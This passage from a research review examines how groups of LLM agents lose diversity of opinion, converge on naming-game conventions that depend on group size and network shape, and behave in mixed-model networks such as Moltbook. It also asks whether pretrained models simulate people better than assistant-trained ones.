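Under this rule, agents become more alike and more moderate at the same time, so a population that starts balanced around neutral should end close to it. Fadel and colleagues' populations started balanced, but their average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side. In 21 of those 53, all 25 agents were either strongly for or strongly against.

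The averaging rule can't easily explain a group ending exactly at +1, even if agents have unequal weights. If everybody listens mainly to one extreme agent, the group will end near that agent's opinion, but it will reach exactly +1 only if all the lasting influence belongs to agents that started there. Fadel and colleagues started only four of the 25 agents at +1.

Solo drift can't explain the extreme endings by itself either, because agents on their own became less extreme. Their average distance from neutral fell to 0.60, and it rose in only 3 of 36 solo runs. Something in the conversation must have pushed the groups towards the extremes. Perhaps a small majority fills the prompts with arguments for its side, which wins over a few more agents, until hardly any are left to argue for the other side. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

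The same two forces as in Brockers and colleagues' equation could also take a group beyond its starting range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, propose that every agent has a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps pulling it whatever its neighbours write. Suppose an agent gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.60, its neighbour gives it 0.50, and the anchor is at 0.95. If the agent moves a fifth of the way towards the neighbour and three tenths of the way towards the anchor, it ends up at

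0.60 + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.60) + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.685

which is higher than either agent's opinion. An outsider might think that the two had convinced each other.

In their experiment, three agents at a time diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. The probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above any agent's starting value in 77 per cent of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, and in about a quarter with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. The anchor also helped to predict new runs for Llama, but for gpt-oss-20b it gave worse predictions than plain averaging. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) likewise found that most of its models fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a version of DeGroot's in which people also stay attached to their first opinion. Under both DeGroot's model and this version, opinions stay within the range in which the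 group started.

Dhayalkar's measurements suggest that drift accounts for much of why agents depart from averaging. He told an agent what probability it had supposedly given before, showed it a peer's figure, and asked again. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 per cent of the new answers lay outside the range between the two figures. When he counted only those that also went against the model's drift without a peer, the share was 38 per cent for the smallest model and 4 to 13 per cent for the other seven.

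### Three attempts to keep agents apart

If conversation causes part of the loss of diversity, changing how agents read and answer each other should reduce that loss. Fadel and colleagues tested three such changes, each on all 108 group runs.

**Private Anchor** has each agent write a private reply and a public one that its neighbours read. The prompt for the public reply tells the agent to put 75 to 95 per cent of the weight on its own view, and more within that range when several neighbours have just moved in the same direction without giving a reason.

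**Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate** changes what each agent reads. The program merges near-identical arguments, sorts the rest by side, and adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason to believe them. If one side has almost disappeared, the program brings back its recent arguments. Each agent answers twice, once with the arguments for the proposal listed first and once with those against it first. Its stance changes only if both answers move in the same direction, and then only by the smaller of the two moves. An agent whose stance hasn't changed for two rounds also has to answer a devil's advocate.

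**Role-Grounding Reasoning** changes only the instructions. The agent must first write a sentence about the issue from the perspective of its job, then reason from that sentence. It may not use agreement as a reason.

| | Variance after ten rounds | Runs with more variance than without the strategy | Runs ending in consensus or on one side | Average round in which half the variance was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
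| No strategy | 0.113 | – | 53 | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 46 | 3.9 |
| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Role grounding | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 47 | 3.6 |

All three strategies delayed the collapse by about one round, and none prevented it. The last column leaves out runs that never lost half their variance (17 with the order-balanced debate and 3 without any strategy), so the average understates the delay in some groups.

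The order-balanced debate recovered a little over half of the gap between groups and solo agents. Part of this recovery follows from the method itself, because a rule that discards every change on which two answers disagree will keep agents at their current positions even if the arguments influence them just as much as before. The program also used the scoring model to decide which changes to accept, so the same model both influenced and measured the result.

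Role grounding made agents' jobs much easier to recognise. By round ten, a simple classifier could identify an agent's job from its text 74 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent without the strategy and 16 per cent by chance. Yet 47 groups still ended on one side, and the runs in which jobs became easiest to recognise were hardly more likely to keep their variety. Agents with different jobs mostly supported the same policy for different reasons.

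### Stronger models and firmer personas

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are small by current standards, and larger ones don't all behave the same way. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, then repeated the runs without discussion. The agents filled in a six-item questionnaire after every round, so the study didn't need a second model to interpret their texts. The table gives the standard deviation of their opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, which started at 0.47.

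| | Without discussion | With discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | +0.09 |

Agents on GPT-4.1 moved apart when left alone, and discussion brought them together. Agents on Claude Opus 5 lost most of their variety with or without discussion. On Claude Sonnet 5, discussion preserved some differences that agents lost when left alone. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 would look almost identical to a researcher who saw only the groups.

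The researchers then gave the agents firmly committed personas, half on each side. Without discussion, every agent in all five models stayed on its side for all 20 rounds. With discussion, 40 per cent of the agents on Claude Opus 5 ended up on the other side, and the standard deviation was 0.18 instead of 0.41. So agents on Claude Opus 5 lost their variety through drift when their personas were loose and through conversation when they were firm. Agents on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed divided either way.

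The share of the loss due to conversation apparently varies from case to case. In Shao's card puzzle, too, hiding the messages removed most of the agreement in chat mode but little of it in reasoning mode, although both modes used the same DeepSeek model. Each result in the table above comes from only a few repeated runs on one topic. On a second topic, the four-day week, the models ranked in much the same order by how varied their groups remained.

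### What would separate the causes

Fadel and colleagues' main finding is probably sound for the models they used. The effect is large, appears in all three models, and is just as frequent (98 of 108 runs) when the agents' own labels replace those of the scoring model. That is reassuring, because only one team member checked the scoring by hand. The scoring model tended to rate texts as slightly more extreme than that person did. This could inflate the share of groups that ended at a pole, but it can't easily explain why the same agents looked moderate alone.

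The size of the effect is less certain. The program assigned the agents' opinions as labels, with no life story to support them, so the agents may have given them up unusually easily. But 13 of the 25 agents had the instruction about confirmation bias. The same instruction left groups more varied in the 2023 study of opinion networks, so groups without it might have lost even more diversity. Assigning opinions also hides any persona collapse that would have made the agents alike from the start.

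A cleaner experiment would add two steps between the solo run and the group:

| Run | What each agent reads besides its own last reply | What the difference from the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | – |
| Unrelated text | 24 texts about another question | The effect of a longer prompt |
| Recorded peers | The same 24 opening statements in every round | The effect of other agents' arguments |
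| Live group | The 24 latest replies | The effect of agents reacting to one another |

The instruction about strong wording should appear in every round or in none. If agents then stop losing diversity when alone, the prompt caused most of the original loss.

The researchers should also ask the model for its opinion without a persona, then start some groups with a majority that disagrees with that opinion. For example, the model might lean against higher immigration while 17 of 25 agents start in favour. If such groups usually end in favour, the majority is prevailing, but if they usually end against, the model's opinion is prevailing. Fadel and colleagues started their groups evenly balanced and didn't compare the winning side with each model's default opinion, so their results fit both explanations.

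These runs don't show whether the agents lose too much variety, because they included no human group for comparison. Researchers could repeat the first and last runs with people. Some would state their opinion on immigration ten times without reading anyone else's, and others would spend ten rounds reading and answering 24 strangers. People writing alone would probably restate their opinions more faithfully than a model that lost 44 per cent of its variance, but nobody has tested them on the same questions with the same scoring.

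## Whether individual preferences and group size predict what the group settles on

If agents drift towards the base model's own opinion, researchers should be able to predict where a group will end up by first asking the model for that opinion. This is hard to test in a discussion about immigration, because agents react to whole paragraphs. In the naming game, which Bin Tareaf included in SILICA, each message is a single word, so researchers can measure how an agent responds to everything it might remember.

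### How the game works

The naming game is a simple model of how people come to share a word or a greeting when nobody is in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play it as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets a prompt with the rules, a list of names in random order, and a record of its last five encounters, including both players' choices and the points.
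3. Both agents choose a name at the same time. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
4. The program adds the encounter to both agents' memories, drops anything older than the last five, and picks the next pair.

The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a group. Agents have a reason to match their current partner, but no reason to get the whole group to agree.

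The names were ten letters of the alphabet. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama all reached a convention, in which every agent used the same letter. Larger groups of up to 200 agents also reached one.

### A preference that single agents lack

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even though every letter works equally well, and the favourites differed between models. The order of the list can't explain this, because the program shuffled it for every agent at every encounter, much as Bin Tareaf later did.

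Agents sometimes prefer a letter from the start. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A, and A became the convention. But groups also had favourites when single agents had none. To show this, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M and recorded thousands of first choices by agents with an empty memory:

| | First choices of M | Groups that settled on M |
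|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the agents' first choices differ significantly from an even split. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the groups' additional preference "collective bias". The evidence for it is weak in Claude, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the bias in the Llama models.

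The team traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the agents' third encounter. After one encounter, agents nearly always repeat their name if it matched their partner's and switch to their partner's name if it didn't. This pattern treats the two names almost alike, and agents choose M 48.7 per cent of the time in their second encounter.

An agent that has failed to match its partner twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chooses M 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chooses Q only 45.1 per cent of the time, though the two rates would be equal if the letters were interchangeable. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents choose M 56.3 per cent of the time in their third encounter. Agents then match more often on M and repeat the choice, until the whole group uses it. A test of these agents after one encounter would have found,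 if anything, a slight preference for Q.

Post-training doesn't seem to be necessary for this. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 initially had no preference between two random strings, but by the second encounter it chose one of them 63 per cent of the time.

### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that these agents, too, may be repeating experiments memorized from their training data. A group that copies the players in published coordination games, where players gain by making the same choice, would look exactly like a group that developed a convention on its own.

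Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the simulation's rules and asked what the set-up resembled, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but they were less reliable at predicting the final outcome. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the simulation's code favours a name once two agents have matched on it, which makes agreement less surprising.

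Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models had recognised a two-player game. When the team asked whether the opponent was one player or a whole population, every model answered "one player" every time. The best strategy against one partner is to stick with the first name that works. If agents in a group did this rigidly, different pairs would stick with different names and the group would never agree.

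According to the reply, it is also true that no account of the game in the training data could specify whether Q or M should win, and that the favourites differ between models. Llama 3.1 groups that started with every agent using Q switched to M without outside pressure, although the models' own advice was to keep a name that works.

This answer is convincing about which name wins, but less so about why agents agree at all, since an agent may follow its partner because it has read about such games. Anyone who cites these groups as evidence that humanlike conventions arise spontaneously has to address that possibility. But having read about the games doesn't explain why agents' first choices fail to predict the winner.

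### Eleven pairs of words

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), by the same team and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, studies how the outcome depends on group size. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. Each game used one of eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "he" and "she".

Calling a model for every move would be too expensive in large groups, so the team measured each model's choices once and stored them. An encounter has four possible records, since the agent and its partner each choose one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore have

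1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

different memories, including the empty one. For each memory, the team recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. The program could then simulate thousands of agents by drawing their choices from this table.

Flint and colleagues checked this shortcut in their 2025 preprint. For 64 memories of three encounters each, they compared Phi-4's stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers. The two differed significantly in four of the 64 cases, about as many as chance would produce. In the three combinations of model and word pair they checked, simulated groups also settled on each word about as often as live groups.

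In simulations with 24 agents, groups' final choices differed from their agents' first choices in three ways. With "American" and "Mexican", agents on both GPT-4o and Llama tended to start with "Mexican", and interaction amplified this preference, so their groups settled on it even more often. With "White" and "African", agents on both models started out neutral, but their groups favoured "African". With "straight" and "gay", agents initially preferred "straight", but most groups settled on "gay".

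An agent's first choice can be a poor guide to what its group settles on. When the options were "her" and "his", agents on all four models had nearly identical initial tendencies, yet groups on QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her" while groups on GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his". In the standard rule-based version of the game, by contrast, agents have a fixed preference, which interaction can only amplify. The words are only labels in a matching game, so the groups' choices don't reveal the models' attitudes to the people named.

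### Three agents and a thousand

For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" depended on their size:

| Agents in the group | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The stored probabilities were the same in every row, and the agents had no information about their group's size. In a pilot with ten agents, a team would see "White" win more than a quarter of the time and might conclude that either word could become the convention, but with 1,000 agents "White" would never win.

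Outcomes for the other pairs also became more predictable as groups grew, but at very different rates. With "short" and "tall", the same word won every time even in groups of two Llama agents. With "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in groups of up to about 10,000 QwQ agents.

Group size can change which word is the favourite. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more. The groups in the simulated Korean panel are that large, while those in DEBATE have only four members, though there is no reason to expect discussions to change at the same size.

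In a small group, chance largely decides the outcome. If three agents have no initial preference between two words, all three make the same first choice in a quarter of groups, and that word then has a large advantage. Among 1,000 such agents, each word nearly always gets between 47 and 53 per cent of the first choices. Neither gets a large early lead by chance, so the outcome depends on how agents respond to what they remember.

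### The average dynamics

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the individual agents with an equation for the share of the group that has each memory:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The double sum is the rate at which agents acquire memory k, and the −xₖ term is the rate at which agents with memory k enter their next encounter, where they usually lose it.

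Physicists call this a mean-field equation because it treats every agent as if it interacted with the group's average. The equation has no randomness, so the same starting mixture of memories always leads to the same result.

A fixed point is a mixture that no longer changes, such as one where every agent remembers only "African". It is stable if the group returns to it after a few agents deviate. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures that lead the group to it.

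In the preprint's stability analysis, both words are stable for GPT-4o in the "White" and "African" game. A large group that already used "White" would keep using it, but a group that starts with empty memories is in the basin of attraction of "African", so it never reaches "White". For Llama, "straight" isn't stable, so a group would eventually abandon it even if every agent used it at first. Neither "less" nor "more" is stable for Llama, and large groups keep using both.

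The following invented example has a much simpler memory. Agents remember the words of their last three partners and choose the majority word, with one exception. If two partners used Q and one used M, the agent still chooses M a fifth of the time. If everyone updates at once and M has a share of m in this round, its share in the next is

m³ + 3m²(1 − m) + 0.2 × 3m(1 − m)²

The three terms are for agents that remember three, two and one partners using M, respectively. The share stays the same if it is 0, 2/7 (about 29 per cent) or 1. If it starts above 2/7, it grows to 1, and if it starts below 2/7, it falls to 0.

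Suppose each agent has a 40 per cent chance of choosing M at first. In a very large group, M's share rises from 40 to 44, 49, 56, 66 and 78 per cent, and finally to 100, so the group settles on a word that most agents did not choose at first.

In a small group, the share of agents who choose M may start far from 40 per cent. In 22 per cent of three-agent groups, nobody chooses M at first, and these groups settle on Q. The starting share is below 2/7 in 17 per cent of groups of ten, about 1 per cent of groups of 100, and practically no groups of 1,000. Larger groups therefore reverse the agents' first preference more reliably.

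### What researchers would have to measure

The table's 1,365 rows together predict what the group settles on, at least when any two agents can meet, but the one row that gives an agent's first choice does not. This fits the earlier argument that an agent's responses to every possible history, along with the rules of the environment, determine how the group behaves. The naming game is unusual because a team can measure all of those responses.

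The result also makes a shared prior harder to detect. GPT-4o has no preference between "White" and "African" when asked once, yet 1,000 of its agents always settle on the same word. The agents share a way of responding to particular histories, and adding agents makes its effect more certain. A researcher who checks the model's default opinion before a simulation, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did with their agent that had no party, could miss this tendency.

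*In Search of Machine Normativity (2026)* questions whether a convention that wins in every run is a norm, since the name a group settles on should be able to vary between runs. By this standard, the same kind of convention could be a norm in a small group but not in a large one.

Even the full table of probabilities doesn't always predict what the group settles on, because the outcome can depend on which agents meet. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put agents with the same stored probabilities on different networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two, both on GPT-4o, the word that won most runs depended on the network. For example, "she" won every run against "he" when any two of 10,000 agents could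 meet, but "he" won 95 per cent of runs when each agent could meet only the same four neighbours.

The network can also determine whether a group agrees at all. Large Llama groups never settled on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The agreement disappeared when the neighbours kept changing, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners again.

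### Beyond two words

The method's main limitation is that it works only for very small games. With the ten letters of the original experiment, an encounter has 100 possible records instead of four, and an agent could have about ten billion different memories. Nobody could measure a model's response to each of those memories, or to every possible discussion of a topic like immigration.

Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Initially neutral agents still developed a collective preference that grew with group size. The team hasn't yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

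Group size can have different effects in other tasks. Flint and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that could see the whole group's state failed to agree once the group became too large. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies (2026)* tested three models on opinion questions in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence on each agent stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the model's bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. Because individual agents' responses changed with group size, a table of responses measured in a group of 20 might not be accurate for a group of 500.

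The randomness setting, called temperature, may matter too. Flint and colleagues found the same patterns at different temperatures. But in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a version of the naming game where the listener answers yes or no to a proposed word. They found that a higher temperature slowed agreement in Llama 3.1 8B but sped it up in Phi-3. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 groups still hadn't agreed after 175,000 encounters.

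In the main study, all the agents in a group ran on the same model. In games between different models, *Who Is the Influencer? (2026)* found that the stronger model's preferred name takes over. The agents also had no personas, and neither Flint Ashery and colleagues nor Flint and colleagues claim to simulate people. Their results show that a group can settle on something other than its members' first choices, but they don't show that the effect would be the same if the agents had personas.

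### The missing human groups

Human groups also form conventions in the naming game, and a committed minority whose members always use a different word can overturn them. In human experiments, the minority had to be about a quarter of the group. In the language model groups that Flint Ashery and colleagues tested, it had to be from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the word. Bin Tareaf could estimate the figure for seven of his twelve models, and none fell within the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. Five needed at least 30 per cent. The other two needed 20 per cent, which is close to the human range given that he tested only a few minority sizes.

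These experiments don't show whether human groups develop preferences that their members lack individually. To find out, researchers could have people play with the same words and points as the agents, in groups of different sizes, and record both their first choices and the final convention. To distinguish a 60 per cent preference from an even split, they would need about 200 groups of three. Ten groups of 100 would provide strong evidence if they all settled on the same word, but that would take 1,000 people.

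Researchers could also show people invented histories and ask what they would choose next. Collecting 30 answers for each of the 1,365 memories would require about 41,000 answers, or 50 each from about 820 people. If these answers predicted what human groups settle on, researchers could compare them with a model's table row by row to find which responses make simulated groups differ from human ones.

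If the answers didn't predict the human groups, people would probably be using information missing from the table. They can remember more than five encounters, and they differ in ways that an average would hide. They may also work out what kind of game they are in. In an earlier human experiment that Flint Ashery and colleagues describe in their reply, several players said they had guessed at some point that their partner had changed.

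## Whether mixed models or different training make groups realistic

If agents behave too much alike because they share a base model, the simplest fix is to run them on several different models. Another is to replace models trained as assistants with models trained to behave like people. If either works, the gap between realistic individuals and realistic groups may be only a flaw in today's agents.

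Some evidence supports mixing models. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026), agents each running on a different base model had richer and more interactive discussions than agents all running on Qwen3. But other language models judged the discussions, and a richer discussion isn't necessarily closer to one that people would have.

### Several models in one network

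Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran 214 simulated social networks in which agents post and comment. Each persona came from a real agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and consisted of that agent's name, short biography and up to five of its posts. Each network had 20 agents running on two base models, 30 on three, or 40 on four.

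The researchers rotated the models across the personas, so a persona that ran on Qwen3-32B in one simulation ran on gpt-oss-20b in another. If agents on one model had written too large a share of the posts, the program temporarily stopped them from posting, so no model could win attention just by writing more. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in comments per post came from the agent's base model and how much from its persona:

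| Base models in the network | Explained by base model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Agents on gpt-oss-20b received the most comments 94 per cent of the time in the two- and three-model networks that included it. Agents on Magistral-Small usually received fewer comments than their share. The same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small.

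The jump to 31.7 per cent may partly reflect which models were present rather than how many. All 24 of the four-model networks used the same four models, including the most and least popular, while many of the smaller networks lacked one or both of these. But the base model mattered more than the persona in the smaller networks too.

The agents' writing also depended heavily on the model. A simple classifier given the words of a single post or comment identified which of the five models had written it 92 per cent of the time, and which of the 43 personas 33 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 20 per cent for the model and 2.3 per cent for the persona, so the agents did play their personas to some extent. But when Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, each average was usually closest to that of the same model playing a different persona.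 Whatever their personas, agents on gpt-oss-20b were unusually likely to mention audit trails, and agents on GLM-4 were unusually likely to write that something "resonates deeply".

Mixing base models can give a group a realistic spread of opinions for the wrong reason. Suppose 25 agents are divided equally among five jobs, and the five agents in each job run on five different base models. The models' default opinions are −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, and every agent simply gives its model's default. The variance is 0.5, the same as in a human group spread evenly across those five opinions. But the average opinion in every job is 0, and two nurses, for example, disagree only because they run on different models.

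To predict how nurses will react to a new policy, a simulation must capture how people's opinions vary with their experiences. Running all the nurses on one model wouldn't help, because the model's habits would look like facts about nurses. Mixing models can bring a group's figures closer to human ones without making any agent behave more like a person, as the random players did in the cooperation study.

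Roytburg and Ippolito's results show that mixing models adds a new influence on the outcome, which can outweigh the personas. The results don't show how far a mixed group is from a human group, because the researchers didn't compare their networks with human ones and all five models were fairly small.

### Long conversations between different models

Mixing models might still keep a conversation from narrowing. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, using groups of three agents with no topic or task. The researchers told the agents only that they existed in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever they wanted.

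The team turned the text of each ten-round block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from that of the first block. In 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds, each among agents running on a single model, the distance soon stopped growing. It averaged only 0.19 in the second half, on a scale where 0 indicates identical meaning. The agents kept using new words, but in a separate analysis they covered fewer topics in the last 100 rounds than in the first 100.

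Kong and colleagues had single-model groups discuss six questions from Reddit for as long as the human threads. The human discussions ranged more widely, with an average distance from the opening of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for the agents. The human threads had more participants, but adjusting for this reduced the difference only from 0.140 to 0.126.

Each mixed group had one agent on GPT-4-mini, one on DeepSeek-V3 and one on Phi-4. These groups didn't explore a reliably wider range of meanings than the single-model groups. The team ran only three mixed conversations of 200 rounds each, so they could have missed a modest benefit. They also didn't compare the mixed groups with people.

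Mixing models might not help much. A single agent that kept reading its own earlier text showed the same early movement followed by a plateau. If each model returns to the same few themes when alone, a mixed group may only combine several narrow sets of themes. The models did narrow in different ways, with groups on DeepSeek-V3 moving towards collectivist language over time and groups on GPT-4-mini moving towards individualist language.

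Kong and colleagues also tried giving the three agents biographies of real scholars, such as the economist Herbert Simon. In another test, they altered the internal activity of a Llama model, which reduced its tendency to agree with people by 58 per cent on a separate measure. Neither change reliably widened the conversations, so a general tendency to agree is probably not the main cause of the narrowing. The narrowing also appeared in recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and the team saw no sign that it weakens as models become more capable.

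The team trained a small model to produce varied text. Its conversations became more varied, but mostly because each one turned into a different kind of gibberish. A fix that aims only for variety can therefore increase it without producing anything a person would say.

### Networks with many owners

Moltbook and a similar network called Chirper offer a much larger test of mixing models. Moltbook opened in January 2026 and works like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), owners describe their agent's character in text files and run the agent on a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini.

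Chirper, which resembles X, started in April 2023. Users write a short description of an agent, and the platform runs the agent. It is less varied than Moltbook because the platform chooses the models. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) describes it as running on ChatGPT, while *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a pool of model variants.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper from April 2023 to May 2024. Similarity between agents connected by a follow rose about sixfold over a year, and agents' posts became less like the agents' original descriptions. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, but connected agents would also become more alike if all the agents ignored each other and drifted towards the same default.

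The evidence from Moltbook is mixed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the site's average content soon settled, but individual posts were varied and did not become more alike during the first weeks. After an agent commented on a post, its own posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. Upvotes had no measurable effect on what agents wrote next. By contrast, *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that after writing a post that got many upvotes, agents posted more and moved further from their stated personas.

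Over a longer period, the communities on Moltbook did become less distinct. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit let users create their own communities. The average distance in meaning between two communities was 0.615 on Moltbook and 0.662 on Reddit. The difference was small but grew over the six months. Posts within a community were also more alike on Moltbook than on Reddit.

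*Form Without Function* (2026) attributes part of this sameness to the base models. When the platform changed its instructions to agents, the volume of posts and comments changed, but the agents' vocabulary remained uniform and their identities similar. If this is right, hundreds of thousands of agents with different descriptions, built on several base models, weren't enough to produce much variety.

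The agents didn't settle on a stable shared language, though. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, found that word meanings changed about twice as much from week to week on Moltbook as on Reddit. They suggest that this is because people build on how a community has used a word before, while the models behind the agents don't learn from the community's conversations. Changes in one week also predicted those in the next less well on Moltbook (0.17) than on established Reddit forums (0.31). But a new Reddit forum scored only 0.08 in its first eight weeks, so this second difference may arise because Moltbook was new.

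Some overall patterns do look human. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found that a few agents and posts on Moltbook attract most of the activity and that attention to posts fades over time, as in human communities. But the structure of conversations differs. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found that nested replies were about nine times as common in the early months of several Reddit forums as in the first weeks of Moltbook.

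None of this measures how well agents simulate people, because most of these agents aren't meant to. No agent on Moltbook stands for a particular person whose posts researchers could compare with its own. An agent that tells other agents about life as an AI may be doing what its owner wanted. Comparisons with Reddit show that a network of agents differs from a network of people, but a simulation of Reddit users might use the same models very differently.

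People may also have written or prompted many of the posts. Agents on Moltbook normally wake up at fixed intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used this pattern to classify 15.3 per cent of the agents with enough posts as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as influenced by people. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments in the data. Some of Moltbook's variety may therefore come from people, and some of its repetition may come from a few owners. Researchers can't easily separate these causes from the effects of the models, because the public archive doesn't record which model each agent uses (*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, 2026).

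### Models trained to resemble people

Different training might address the problem more directly. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that researchers should use pretrained models without any post-training. They call such a model a persona mixture, because it learned from many people's writing and can continue a conversation as any of the people who might plausibly be speaking:

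p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(reply | conversation, speaker) × p(speaker | conversation)

The sum covers all possible speakers. Suppose the conversation so far fits a nurse and a hospital porter equally well, and 80 per cent of such nurses but only 20 per cent of such porters would complain about the new rota. The model should then produce a complaint half the time. If the speaker mentions giving injections, the speaker is almost certainly a nurse, and the chance of a complaint rises towards 80 per cent. The team thinks training as an assistant interferes with this because it teaches the model to use one consistent voice.

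The team tested seven models before and after assistant training. Each model read part of a real conversation, such as a Reddit thread or a chat with an AI, and wrote one speaker's next message. Before assistant training, the models predicted people's messages better and wrote more varied ones. They also gave their own messages about the same probability as human ones, whereas after training they gave their own a much higher probability.

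Pretrained models sometimes write messages that don't fit the conversation, and they may lose track of a speaker's intentions when the conversation gets long. Kang and colleagues therefore tried "tandem models", in which a pretrained model writes several candidate messages and an assistant model chooses one without rewriting it. This gave the best overall accuracy and diversity.

These tests cover individual speakers, not interacting groups. They resemble the easier of DEBATE's two settings, in which each agent continues a real human conversation. In a group, several new problems could arise:

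- **Changing speakers.** A short description fits many people, and each call to the model may continue as a different one. If an agent mentions two children in round two, the program has to include this in later prompts, or a childless person may answer in round three.
- **Selection.** Suppose a quarter of the candidate messages are conciliatory and the assistant always picks one of these if it can. With eight candidates, it will find one 90 per cent of the time. The group would then be far more conciliatory than the pretrained model alone, even though the assistant never wrote a word.
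- **Shared responses.** A pretrained version of Llama 3.1 already developed a preference in the naming game that it hadn't shown in its first choice. Skipping assistant training therefore doesn't remove every tendency that agents share.

Pretrained models also made demographic groups too similar in Grief-Albert and colleagues' survey experiment, while the assistant versions exaggerated the differences. Avoiding caricatures may therefore require more information about each person, not just a different model.

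Behavioural fine-tuning, which trains models on records of what people said or did, has better support from tests on groups. In DEBATE, fine-tuning on human discussions brought the agents' average convergence much closer to people's, though the fine-tuned agents predicted individual changes of opinion poorly. The improvement in convergence is the best evidence that at least part of the gap is temporary. The choice of training data matters, however, because training on fictional characters made personas more alike on Xiao and colleagues' personality test.

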